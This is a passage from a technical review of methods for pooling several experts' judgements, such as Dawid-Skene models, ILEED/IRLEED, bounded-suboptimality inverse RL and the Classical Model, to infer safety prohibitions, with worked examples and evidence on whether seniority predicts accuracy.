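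*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to DICES, two collections of chatbot conversations that many people had rated as safe or unsafe. The method assigned its chosen label a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in one collection and 98% in the other, although the raters often disagreed. It estimated that raters recognise an unsafe conversation 78% to 83% of the time, but a safe one only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli attributes this to the method treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

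The certainty comes from multiplying many votes. Suppose 60 raters each call 80% of unsafe conversations unsafe, and 45% of safe ones. Starting from even odds, if 42 of them call a conversation unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe is 99.7%. If 33 do, still a majority, the probability is 0.02%. Nine changed votes move the estimate from near-certainty that the conversation is unsafe to near-certainty that it is safe, and a designer who saw only one of these probabilities couldn't tell that the raters were divided.

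Kohli evaluated the method against the raw split of votes and acknowledged that this penalises the method for doing what it was built to do. The comparison cannot show which answer is correct. For safety rules, it supports keeping the vote counts next to the estimated probability, so that a confident estimate does not hide a real dispute among experts.

### Rare dangers and few shared cases

Neither GLAD nor Raykar and colleagues' method requires every expert to judge every case, because the product for each case includes only the experts who judged it. But the experts' judgements have to overlap, especially on dangerous cases, because agreement is the only evidence of reliability. If 1% of 2,000 actions are dangerous and three experts have all judged the same tenth of the actions, they share on average two dangerous cases, which is too few to tell whether an expert catches 60% of dangers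 or 95%.

When dangers are rare, the program may also sort the actions by something other than danger. It has no definition of "dangerous", so it picks the division into two groups that best explains the votes. If the experts differ more over custom than over danger, for instance because some are stricter with elderly patients, the two groups may be "elderly" and "not elderly".

### Known-answer cases

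A designer can avoid much of this by including some cases whose answers are known from accident records, treatment outcomes or a reliable simulator. Whitehill and colleagues suggest fixing the answers to these cases and letting the program estimate the rest. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project that labels what is seen and heard in videos, did this and also calculated each annotator's starting error rates from the known cases. For in-house experts with no track record, it added the equivalent of 50 earlier correct answers, so it assumed they were reliable rather than measuring their reliability.

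Fixing a few answers isn't always enough. If we mark as real ten of the 60 dangers that only the fifth expert flagged, the program lowers its estimate of the other four experts' reliability from 100% to 80%. But it still treats their four permissions as independent, so it estimates only a 0.1% probability that each of the remaining dangers is real.

The result is much better if the error rates come only from a representative set of known cases and then stay fixed. In such a set, the four experts would catch 40% of dangers, and the fifth would catch all of them and wrongly forbid 1% of safe actions. When only the fifth objects, the estimated probability of danger is then 59%. This is still below the true 87%, because the calculation treats one shared blind spot as four separate opinions, but it is high enough to forbid the action even if wrongly forbidding an action is as bad as wrongly allowing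 one.

Known rates also allow a check that does not depend on independence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that one expert's votes are then enough to estimate what share of actions are dangerous. If Expert B, who forbids 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones, forbids 12.5% of all actions, the dangerous share is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. If this calculation gives very different results for different experts, either a rate is wrong or the experts are not judging the same kind of danger.

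The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. Estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 62 actions already known to be dangerous. A random sample would need about 620 actions to include that many if one in ten is dangerous, and about 6,200 if one in a hundred is. Experts could instead spend that time on cases nobody has settled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* for estimates of quantities such as prices.

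*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends that known-answer questions have certain answers and look like the other questions, so that people treat them the same way. For safety rules, these two requirements conflict, because cases with certain answers tend to be easy and disputed cases are hard. An expert's error rate on easy cases will therefore make them look more reliable than they are on the disputed cases, where reliability matters. Better test cases are ones that were hard when the expert had to decide and whose answers became clear only later.

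### Turning demonstrations into votes

Demonstrations are harder to compare than crowdsourced picture labels, where each label definitely answers the question. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) list three complications: demonstrators may not visit the same situations, each situation depends on what the demonstrator did before, and the best policy may allow several actions. They estimate expertise directly from the actions, without first turning them into votes.

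To use Dawid and Skene's method on inferred prohibitions, we need to decide what an absent action means. The formula can include the number of chances the expert had to act. Counting every absence as a vote to forbid would make an expert with few records look very strict, and ignoring every absence would leave only votes to allow.

Suppose an action would be the best choice in a share $r$ of situations. An expert with a rule against it never takes it. As in the earlier calculation for Dr C, an expert without such a rule still goes through $n$ situations without taking it with probability $(1-r)^n$. The silence therefore has the probability

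$$d+(1-d)(1-r)^n\ \text{ if the action is dangerous,}\qquad f+(1-f)(1-r)^n\ \text{ if it is safe}$$

These two expressions replace $d$ and $f$ for that expert and action. The table uses expert B's rates, an action that is best for one patient in ten, and an initial 10% probability of danger.

| Evidence from expert B | Multiplies the odds of danger by | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable patients | 1 | 10% |
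| 10 patients, action never taken | 2.3 | 20% |
| 30 patients, action never taken | 9.0 | 50% |
| 50 patients, action never taken | 14.6 | 62% |
| Expert B states a prohibition | 16 | 64% |

An expert's silence about an action provides no evidence of danger if the expert has seen no suitable patients. After 50 such patients, it is almost as informative as a stated prohibition. A designer who counted the silence as a full vote after ten patients would estimate the probability of danger at 64% instead of 20%.

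The formula is also valid only if the expert's patients are a random sample. A doctor who refers difficult patients to a colleague because he believes treating them is dangerous has few chances to act, so a small $n$ can itself be a sign that he is following a safety rule.

If a doctor has given dose 5 to forty patients with an arrhythmia, the method should count this as one judgement, not forty. Otherwise the other experts' estimated reliability will depend on how closely they agree with the expert with the most demonstrations.

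## Estimating expertise from behaviour in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a machine to act as its demonstrators do. Beliaev and colleagues estimate the demonstrators' skill from their actions instead of from votes. Results in this field concern policies and rewards, so applying them to prohibitions is an extrapolation.

### Skill as a mixture of the best policy and chance

Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one best policy, $\pi^*$. Each demonstrator follows it part of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. If demonstrator $i$ has expertise $\rho_i(s)$ in situation $s$, the probability of action $a$ is

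$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. Expertise varies because situations call for different skills. One list of numbers, $f(s)$, describes how much the situation depends on each skill, and another, $\omega_i$, describes how good the demonstrator is at each:

$$\rho_i(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(s)\cdot\omega_i}}$$

The program adjusts the policy and both lists together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. It needs a record of who made each demonstration, but not of how good anyone is or what reward they earned.

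Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three situations and three actions. Situation 1 requires one skill, situation 3 another, and situation 2 both. Demonstrator 1 scores 50 on the first skill and −1.79 on the second, which gives an expertise of almost 1 in situation 1 but 0.14 in situation 3. The best policy in situation 3 takes the third action 80% of the time, so demonstrator 1 takes it 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86/3 = 40% of the time. Demonstrator 2 has the opposite strengths and takes it 80% of the time. A machine that copied both equally would take it 60% of the time, whereas ILEED recovers the best policy's 80%.

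### When the records determine the policy

Different combinations of policy and expertise can fit the same records. If the best policy takes three actions 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, a perfect demonstrator takes them at those rates. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.4 takes them at the same rates if the best policy always takes the first action, because 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6. The program could therefore choose the second policy when the first is correct, multiply everyone's expertise in that situation by 0.4, and still make the same predictions.

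Beliaev and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can disappear when situations share skills. In their example, expertise in situation 2 depends on the sum of the two skill scores. The program can lower a demonstrator's expertise in situation 1 only by lowering the first skill score, which also lowers expertise in situation 2. Multiplying expertise in situation 1 by 0.4 also multiplies expertise in situation 2 by 0.4 for a demonstrator whose scores are both 0, but by 0.82 for one whose scores are both 2. A wrong policy in situation 2 would need the same factor for everyone, so it cannot fit both demonstrators unless another adjustment happens to cancel the difference, which becomes less likely with more demonstrators.

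The proof assumes that we already know which skills each situation calls for, and that every demonstrator sometimes visits every situation. The second assumption is a problem for safety rules, because an expert who obeys a prohibition never enters the forbidden situations.

### What ILEED achieved

ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings and earned 7% more reward on average. In a grid with obstacles to avoid, where nine of the ten simulated demonstrators acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 and plain imitation scored 0.18. In a grid with a strip of lava, both scored 0.95, so estimating expertise did not help there.

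Two tests used human data. In the first, six people of varying skill operated a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best competing method. In the second, on chess endgames, ILEED's estimates of expertise rose with the players' ratings, from 0.921 for the lowest-rated fifth to 0.933 for the highest-rated fifth.

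Only one experiment used demonstrators whose expertise varied with the situation. Three simulated demonstrators had each mastered a different one of three tasks, and in the other two they followed a good policy just 1% of the time. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.19 for a version of ILEED that estimated a single expertise level per demonstrator. In the earlier experiments, letting the estimate vary with the situation had not helped. The simulated demonstrators also erred by choosing random actions, exactly as the model assumes.

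*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) addresses the same problem with a method that scores the demonstrators' expertise and the quality of the data, then keeps learning by acting. According to the paper, a reliable signal is extremely difficult to extract if all the demonstrators have very low expertise.

### The consistently cautious expert

Experts who follow an extra safety rule do not err at random. For example, four drivers might often come up behind a slow lorry on a bend, where each can overtake, stay behind, pull over or turn back. Three might always overtake, while the fourth always stays behind.

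If each driver has the same number of records, ILEED fits the data best by treating overtaking as right and the fourth driver as having no expertise at all. This explains the fourth driver's behaviour very poorly, because a driver who chose at random would stay behind only a quarter of the time, and would do so twenty times in a row about once in a trillion tries. But the model has no better explanation, because any policy that sometimes stayed behind would make the other three drivers' records less probable.

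GLAD makes a similar mistake when it treats caution as a lack of skill. If only the fourth driver knows that the bend hides oncoming traffic, the program would miss a prohibition. The version with one expertise level per person would also trust this driver less in every situation. If the fourth driver acted like the others in 80% of situations, the estimated expertise would be 73%.

Before accepting a low estimate of a demonstrator's expertise, a designer can check whether the supposed errors are scattered over the available actions. Random errors should be scattered, while a demonstrator following a rule will depart from the expected action in the same way each time.

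The model also handles hard prohibitions badly because it gives every action some probability whenever expertise is below 1. Under the model, a doctor with an expertise of 0.8 who chose among ten doses would give each dose at least 2% of the time, and would have a more than 98% chance of giving any particular dose to at least one of 200 patients. Real doctors probably give a lethal dose by mistake less often than a harmless one.

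### Separating bias from noise

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended ILEED to infer rewards and gave each demonstrator a bias as well as a level of noise. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator $i$ pursues the true reward $r$ plus a personal deviation $\epsilon_i$:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta_i\,Q_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)}$$

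$Q$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$, according to that demonstrator's own view of the reward. $\beta_i$ measures how precisely the demonstrator pursues that total reward.

This model can describe the cautious driver. Suppose staying behind is worth 0 and overtaking is worth 1, but the driver's deviation lowers the value of overtaking by 3, to −2. With $\beta=1$ and only these two options, the driver overtakes 12% of the time, and with $\beta=5$, less than once in 20,000 times. A precise demonstrator also has more influence on the shared reward, so consistent behaviour is no longer mistaken for incompetence.

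In a simulated spacecraft-landing task with precise but biased demonstrators, IRLEED earned 1.14 times the best demonstrator's reward, and ILEED earned 0.85 times that reward. In the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, both earned 1.05 times the best demonstrator's reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani generated each demonstrator's bias separately and at random. A bias common to all the demonstrators would be much harder to remove, because it would look like part of the shared reward.

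The method also has to separate the shared reward from personal deviations, because otherwise the program could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by their deviations. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large deviations, which affects whose view counts as biased. In a simplified case, four equally precise drivers value overtaking at 1, 1, 1 and −1. A penalty on squared deviations makes the shared value their average, 0.5, so the machine overtakes and the fourth driver's caution counts as bias. If the fourth driver's value were −5, the average would be −0.5 and the machine would stay behind. But a driver who never overtakes would behave the same at −5 as at −50, so the records don't show how much weight the caution deserves.

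Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than older methods. Applying such a method to prohibitions would require showing that it can keep a correct rule that only one expert follows. IRLEED is designed to do the opposite, removing individual departures from the shared reward.

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) instead assumes that every expert acts optimally, but for their own weighting of several objectives. An expert who takes two different actions in the same situation must then consider them equally good, whereas ILEED would attribute some of that variation to chance.

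### Keeping the rewards that fit everyone

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the designer set a limit for each demonstrator on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Their method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, and it does not model how people make mistakes.

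The idea has a geometric form. Each policy spends a certain share of its time on each pair of situation and action, with later steps counting less. If we treat these shares as coordinates, every policy is a point, and all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction, and the best policy under it is the point furthest in that direction. For an optimal demonstrator at a corner of the shape, the compatible rewards form a cone of directions in which no other point lies further. For an imperfect demonstrator, the limit allows a shortfall and so widens the set of compatible directions. The method keeps the overlap of all these sets:

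$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\, r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for every demonstrator } k\Big\}$$

Here $d_k$ is demonstrator $k$'s point, $d$ ranges over all possible points, and $\epsilon_k$ is now the declared limit. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

A small example shows how two poor demonstrators can identify the best action. In a single situation with three actions, A, B and C, demonstrator 1 divides the time equally between A and B, and demonstrator 2 between A and C. Both have a limit of 0.5. The table compares three rewards, each of which gives 1 to a single action and 0 to the others.

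| Rewarded action | Shortfall of demonstrator 1 | Shortfall of demonstrator 2 | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | No |

Neither demonstrator is close to optimal, but only A fits both. Rewards that spread value over several actions can also remain possible. One of them gives every action the same value, which makes everyone optimal, so the machine learns nothing from it. To avoid such rewards, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

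#### When the method recovers the right rewards

Adding a demonstrator can only narrow the set of rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove two bounds on the remaining error, and both require that no declared limit is too small.

The first bound applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. If the mixture spends 5% of its time in the wrong places and has an average limit of 0.02, the best policy falls short by at most 0.12 under any remaining reward.

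The second requires every seriously wrong reward to conflict with at least one demonstrator's limit. It works even if no demonstrator or mixture is close to the best policy, but the demonstrators must together cover the task, and their limits must be nearly exact. For the remaining error to be at most $\delta$, the relevant limits can exceed the demonstrators' real shortfalls by no more than $\delta$.

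They tested the second case on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a walker from one cell to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned reward, where zero is perfect.

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards within all limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

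They also trained a language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each demonstrator knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the rest. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The average over one to five demonstrators was 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

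The maximum-entropy method in these experiments used the same precision for every demonstrator. The results therefore show how much ignoring differences in expertise worsens performance, but not whether declared limits work better than IRLEED's estimates.

#### When a declared limit is wrong

A limit that is too large excludes too little, and a limit of 1 excludes nothing, which can be useful. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct a case in which maximum entropy favours the wrong action because many bad demonstrators outweigh one who is nearly perfect. Their own method ignores the bad demonstrators if those demonstrators' limits are 1. It could protect a cautious minority in the same way, provided the designer already knows whom to trust.

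A limit that is too small can exclude the true reward. In the three-action case, suppose a third demonstrator always takes B and the designer wrongly assumes this is perfect behaviour by setting the limit to 0. Every remaining reward then values B at least as highly as A. The program reports no error, because a reward that treats all actions alike satisfies any set of limits.

The same thing happens when experts disagree about a prohibition. Suppose one driver always overtakes and another never does. If the designer declares both perfect, the only rewards compatible with their behaviour make overtaking and staying behind equally good. The machine may then do either, as under the intersection rule.

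When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. But if the performance measure leaves out a rare danger, it cannot show that the limits have become too tight for the cautious expert.

To adapt the method to prohibitions, a designer could set one limit for each expert on how often they break the true rules and another on how much reward they give up beyond what those rules require. The first limit alone would not be enough, because an empty set of prohibitions always satisfies it. The existing proofs concern rewards, so this version would need its own proof that it keeps the correct prohibitions and eliminates the wrong ones.

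### Following whichever expert does best

If the machine can observe rewards and let the experts take over during training, it does not need to infer skill from their actions. It can measure how well each expert does from each situation. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, define $V^k(s)$ as the total reward to expect if expert $k$ takes over in situation $s$ and finishes the task. The machine follows the expert with the highest value and chooses again at every step:

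$$k(s)=\arg\max_k V^k(s),\qquad V^{\text{switch}}(s)\ge\max_k V^k(s)$$

The inequality means that, from any situation, switching between experts earns at least as much reward as following the best single one. The machine can always stay with its current expert, and it switches only when another has a higher value.

Switching between policies can earn much more reward than following any one of them. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which one policy always goes left and another always goes right. Over ten steps, neither policy can earn a reward of more than 2, but switching between them earns 10.

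Cheng and colleagues based their algorithm, MAMBA, on a related rule that looks one step ahead instead of just copying the current best expert. During training, the learner acts for a while, then a randomly chosen expert finishes the task, and MAMBA uses the result to estimate that expert's values. In simulated control tasks, MAMBA often learned better when they added experts weaker than the first. The benefit shrank in more complex tasks, where the same amount of practice had to cover more estimates.

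Later methods address MAMBA's weaknesses. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) chooses which expert to query instead of picking one at random. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the learner's own policy to the experts, so the learner can improve even when every expert is poor. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns how much weight to give each expert in each situation and measures the result against the best possible mixture. However, *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a review of imitation learning for planning problems, reports that most studies still use one expert.

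The estimates need to be accurate when experts are nearly tied. Hussing and colleagues show that a tiny error in the values can make the machine choose a path that earns nothing, when the right choice would have earned almost the maximum. When they tested their own algorithm on simulated robot arms, it always did at least as well as the best policy it started from, but in some tasks it earned more reward without completing the task more often.

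### Why reward can favour the rule-breaker

An expert who obeys a safety rule gives up reward whenever the rule forbids a higher-reward action. Constraint inference uses that loss as evidence of a prohibition, whereas methods that select experts by reward count it as a reason to imitate someone else.

Suppose a driver gets 100 points for arriving and loses 1 point for each second of driving. A driver who stays behind the lorry takes 60 seconds and scores 40. A driver who overtakes takes 20 seconds and scores 80, but crashes 1% of the time and then scores 0, for an average of 79.2. The machine imitates the second driver. For it to stay behind the lorry, the penalty for a crash would have to exceed 3,920 points. A designer who knew all such penalties would have little need to infer safety rules from demonstrations.

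Switching between experts can also create a danger that no expert would cause alone. For example, one driver might approach junctions fast and brake early, while another approaches slowly and brakes late, and both are safe. If the reward counts only time, the machine copies the first driver's speed and then the second driver's braking, so it enters the junction too fast to stop, yet the guarantee still holds because the machine saves time.

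Cheng and colleagues' result could apply to safety if the program counted violations instead of reward. If it always followed the expert with the fewest expected future violations, it would be, on average, at least as safe from any situation as the safest expert starting there. But to count violations, it would need the rule in advance. It would also have to let the experts take over in situations they would normally avoid, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road or a hospital ward.

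This guarantee no longer holds if the machine chooses the expert with the highest reward among those who are safe enough. For example, ten drivers might each overtake at a different one of ten bends, with a 1% risk of a crash, and drive safely otherwise. Each driver meets a limit of 1% per trip, but a machine that copied a different driver at every bend could overtake at all ten and crash on 9.6% of its trips. The limit has to apply to the machine's whole trip, including risks it has already taken. For hard prohibitions, the designer can apply the reconciled rule first and let the machine choose by reward only among the actions that remain.

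## When to defer to the senior expert

Teams of people often settle a conflict over safety by doing what the most senior person says, without estimating anyone's error rates. A designer who wants a machine to follow this custom has three options. The machine can always follow the senior expert's rule, defer to the senior expert only in disputed cases, or give senior experts a larger initial weight that evidence can change.

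If the senior expert's rule always takes precedence, the designer infers that rule from the senior's own demonstrations and uses the other experts' records only for situations the senior never faced. For example, if Dr A is the senior of the three doctors, the machine allows only doses 1 to 6 for everyone, even though Drs B and C have both given doses 7 and 8 to patients without an arrhythmia.

If the senior settles only disputes, the designer keeps whatever the other experts' rules agree on and asks the senior about the rest. Drs B and C agree about patients without an arrhythmia, so doses 7 and 8 stay allowed and the designer doesn't consult Dr A. For patients with an arrhythmia, they agree only on forbidding 9 and 10. Dr A settles the other eight doses and allows 1 to 6. A majority vote of the three doctors gave the same rule, as it always will when a senior breaks ties between two juniors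 on yes-or-no questions. This arrangement therefore saves the senior's time but gives the senior's opinion no more weight than a junior's.

Deferring to the senior only when two juniors disagree can be safer than relying on the senior alone. Suppose each junior misses 20% of dangers and wrongly forbids 10% of safe actions, and the senior errs half as often. If their errors are independent, the three together miss 7.2% of dangers and forbid 1.9% of safe actions, compared with 10% and 5% for the senior alone. If one action in ten is dangerous, the senior has to examine only 19% of the actions. The senior alone would miss fewer dangers only if the senior's miss rate were below 5.9%.

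### A starting weight that evidence can change

As in Raykar and colleagues' method, a designer can express trust in an expert as an imaginary record of earlier answers. Suppose that record contains $c_0$ dangers caught out of $n_0$, and the expert then catches $c$ out of $n$ known dangers in a test. The estimated detection rate is

$$d=\frac{c_0+c}{n_0+n}$$

For example, the designer might first assume that the senior catches 90% of dangers and a junior 70%, and that each wrongly forbids 10% of safe actions. On a test with 20 known dangers, the senior then catches 12 and the junior 18. The table shows the results for a short and a long imaginary record. The last two rows are for an action that the junior forbids and the senior allows, assuming one action in ten is dangerous.

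| | Record of 10 dangers | Record of 100 dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Senior's detection rate after the test | 70% | 85% |
| Junior's detection rate after the test | 83% | 73% |
| Probability of danger before the test | 8% | 8% |
| Probability of danger after the test | 24% | 12% |

If a missed danger is five times as bad as a false prohibition, the machine should forbid an action when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 17%. With the short record, the test changes the decision from allowing the action to forbidding it. With the long record, the machine still follows the senior, even though the senior did much worse on the test. With an endless, error-free record, the machine would always follow the senior. The right record length depends on how well seniority predicts reliability.

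### Eleven intensive-care consultants

Sylolypavan and colleagues looked for a "super expert" whose judgement could settle disagreements in intensive care. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital had labelled the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate. The consultants' labels showed fair agreement (Fleiss' kappa = 0.383).

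The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Within an hour of the record, half the patients had left intensive care alive and half had died there. An A counted as correct for the survivors and an E for those who died. The models agreed with each other even less than the consultants had, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.255. They agreed more about patients who died than about those who were ready to leave.

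A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 on the Swiss patients. The researchers then kept only the consultants whose labels were "learnable", meaning a model trained on some of a consultant's labels could predict the rest with a score above 0.7. A model trained on the majority vote of this smaller group scored 0.438.

The score is the share of patients classified correctly, so a model that gave every patient an A would have scored 0.5. Both majority models did worse because any label from B to D counted as wrong. Two of the three consultants with the most learnable labels also had the models that most often predicted a patient would leave alive. Part of the improvement may therefore come from choosing consultants who used the end of the scale more often, rather than those with better judgement.

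An expert whose labels are learnable is consistent but not necessarily correct. A doctor who always forbids dose 5 because of a misremembered guideline would produce perfectly learnable labels. Consistent experts can also conflict with each other. Models trained on the labels of two of the consultants with learnable labels agreed poorly (kappa 0.27). Filtering out experts whose labels are hard to learn could even remove the best informed, when they use information missing from the record, as the emergency physicians did with blood thinners.

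The study is weak evidence about seniority, because the labels were anonymous and the researchers didn't know which consultants were senior. Instead, they checked whether the consultants whose labels were easier to learn also had the models that did best on the Swiss patients, as they would expect if a super expert existed. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea. But with only eleven consultants, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.85. The group also contained no junior doctors for comparison, because consultant is the most senior grade in British hospitals.

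### Status and accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) provides more direct evidence. In six workshops, 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their field, then answered five to ten of them. They largely agreed on who would do best, even when they had heard only a minute's introduction from each person. Within each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94.

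The ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops, with negative values meaning that highly rated experts were closer to the truth. None was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, and four of the six correlations were negative. Their average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.19, just short of significance. Status may therefore predict accuracy slightly, but it would account for less than 4% of the variation.

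After discussing their answers, the experts answered again in private, and average accuracy improved in every workshop. The group's average answer was then at least about as good as the highest-status person's in all but one workshop, where that person was slightly ahead. This comparison favours the group because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion but the highest-status person's answers from before it.

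*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of 76 people with knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, also found no clear difference in accuracy by age or academic title. However, people who had published at least one report or paper judged their own uncertainty somewhat better than those who had not.

Experience may affect strictness more than accuracy. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people judged whether pairs of bumblebee pictures showed the same species. Those with more years of experience answered "don't know" more often and gave fewer wrong answers. They also gave fewer right answers, though this effect was less clear. If safety experts change in the same way, the rules inferred from a senior's records will prohibit more actions than those inferred from a junior's, but won't separate dangerous actions from safe ones any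 better.

### Years of practice and patients' outcomes

Research on doctors can measure results for patients, though it usually studies age or years in practice instead of rank. *Systematic review* (2005) covered 62 evaluations of knowledge or quality of care. Performance fell with years in practice on every outcome in 32 of them and on some outcomes in 13 more. It rose in only two. But a later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covered 63 newer evaluations and found that more experience went with better care on at least some measures in 27 and with worse care in 14. The other 22 showed no link. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery.

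Such comparisons can mislead if senior doctors treat sicker patients. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) reduced this problem by studying doctors who work only in hospitals and take whichever patients arrive during their shifts. The study compared doctors within the same hospital, using 736,537 admissions of people aged 65 or over. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over. If age caused the whole difference, moving 77 patients from the older doctors to the younger ones would prevent one death.

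Among doctors who treated more than about 200 such patients a year, the doctor's age made no detectable difference. Frequent practice may keep skills fresh, but doctors whose skills are declining may also choose to see fewer patients. Tsugawa and colleagues also could not separate the effects of ageing from those of training. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors probably began their careers in another kind of practice.

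Evidence on surgeons is inconsistent. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found that older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, while younger doctors' patients did better in medical care. But an earlier meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found that mortality was 1.14 times as high for the oldest surgeons' patients as for middle-aged surgeons' patients. Heybati and colleagues rated every study they reviewed as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

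This evidence suggests that years in practice should count as only a short imaginary record, although none of it measures whether senior doctors' prohibitions are right. The number of recent cases of the disputed kind that an expert has handled may be a better guide, and the designer can count those in the demonstrations.

### Weights from test questions

A designer can test the experts to find out who is reliable. The best-known method for numerical estimates is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. The experts estimate quantities from their field that they don't know but the organisers do, or soon will. Drivers, for example, might estimate how far a given lorry needs to stop on a wet road. For each quantity, the experts usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

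The three numbers divide the possible answers into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were exactly right would match these shares as badly as this expert did, or worse:

$$\text{accuracy}=P\Big(\chi^2_3\ge 2q\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{s_j}\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the number of questions, $s_j$ is the expected share in part $j$, $p_j$ is the observed share, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if the expert's accuracy falls below a threshold.

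Suppose one expert answers ten questions and the four parts contain one, four, four and one of the true values, which gives an accuracy score of 0.83. For a second, overconfident expert, the counts are three, two, two and three, which gives a score of 0.002. Even if the second expert had twice the first's information score because of narrower ranges, the second expert would get only about 0.4% of the weight.

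The method therefore tends to give most of the weight to very few experts, and can amount to deferring to whoever did best on a short test. In simulations with eight experts and 20 questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that almost all the weight went to one or two people. It also found that the usual score can unfairly penalise well-calibrated experts when the questions are related, because one surprise then affects several answers.

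Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. They weighted the experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions in each study and checked the weights on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. They also shuffled answers at random among the experts in each panel and found that skill varied far more within the real panels than within the shuffled ones, so some experts are more reliable than others, even if status is a poor way to identify them.

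How much the weights add is less clear. Compared with a plain average of the experts' middle values, the weighted combination reduced the typical error by a factor of 1.65. But combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights already reduced it by a factor of 1.46, so the weights contributed only a further factor of 1.13. On the held-out questions, the weighted combination also scored lower than equal weights on Cooke's measure of accuracy (0.43 against 0.54), and it scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower.

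Other researchers have questioned the method. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) recounts that Robert Clemen tested it by leaving out one question at a time and found that it beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out single questions is biased against performance weights, and with their own test they found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 newer studies. Their test still evaluates the combination by the same product of scores that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison for doing this, because it may favour Cooke's method.

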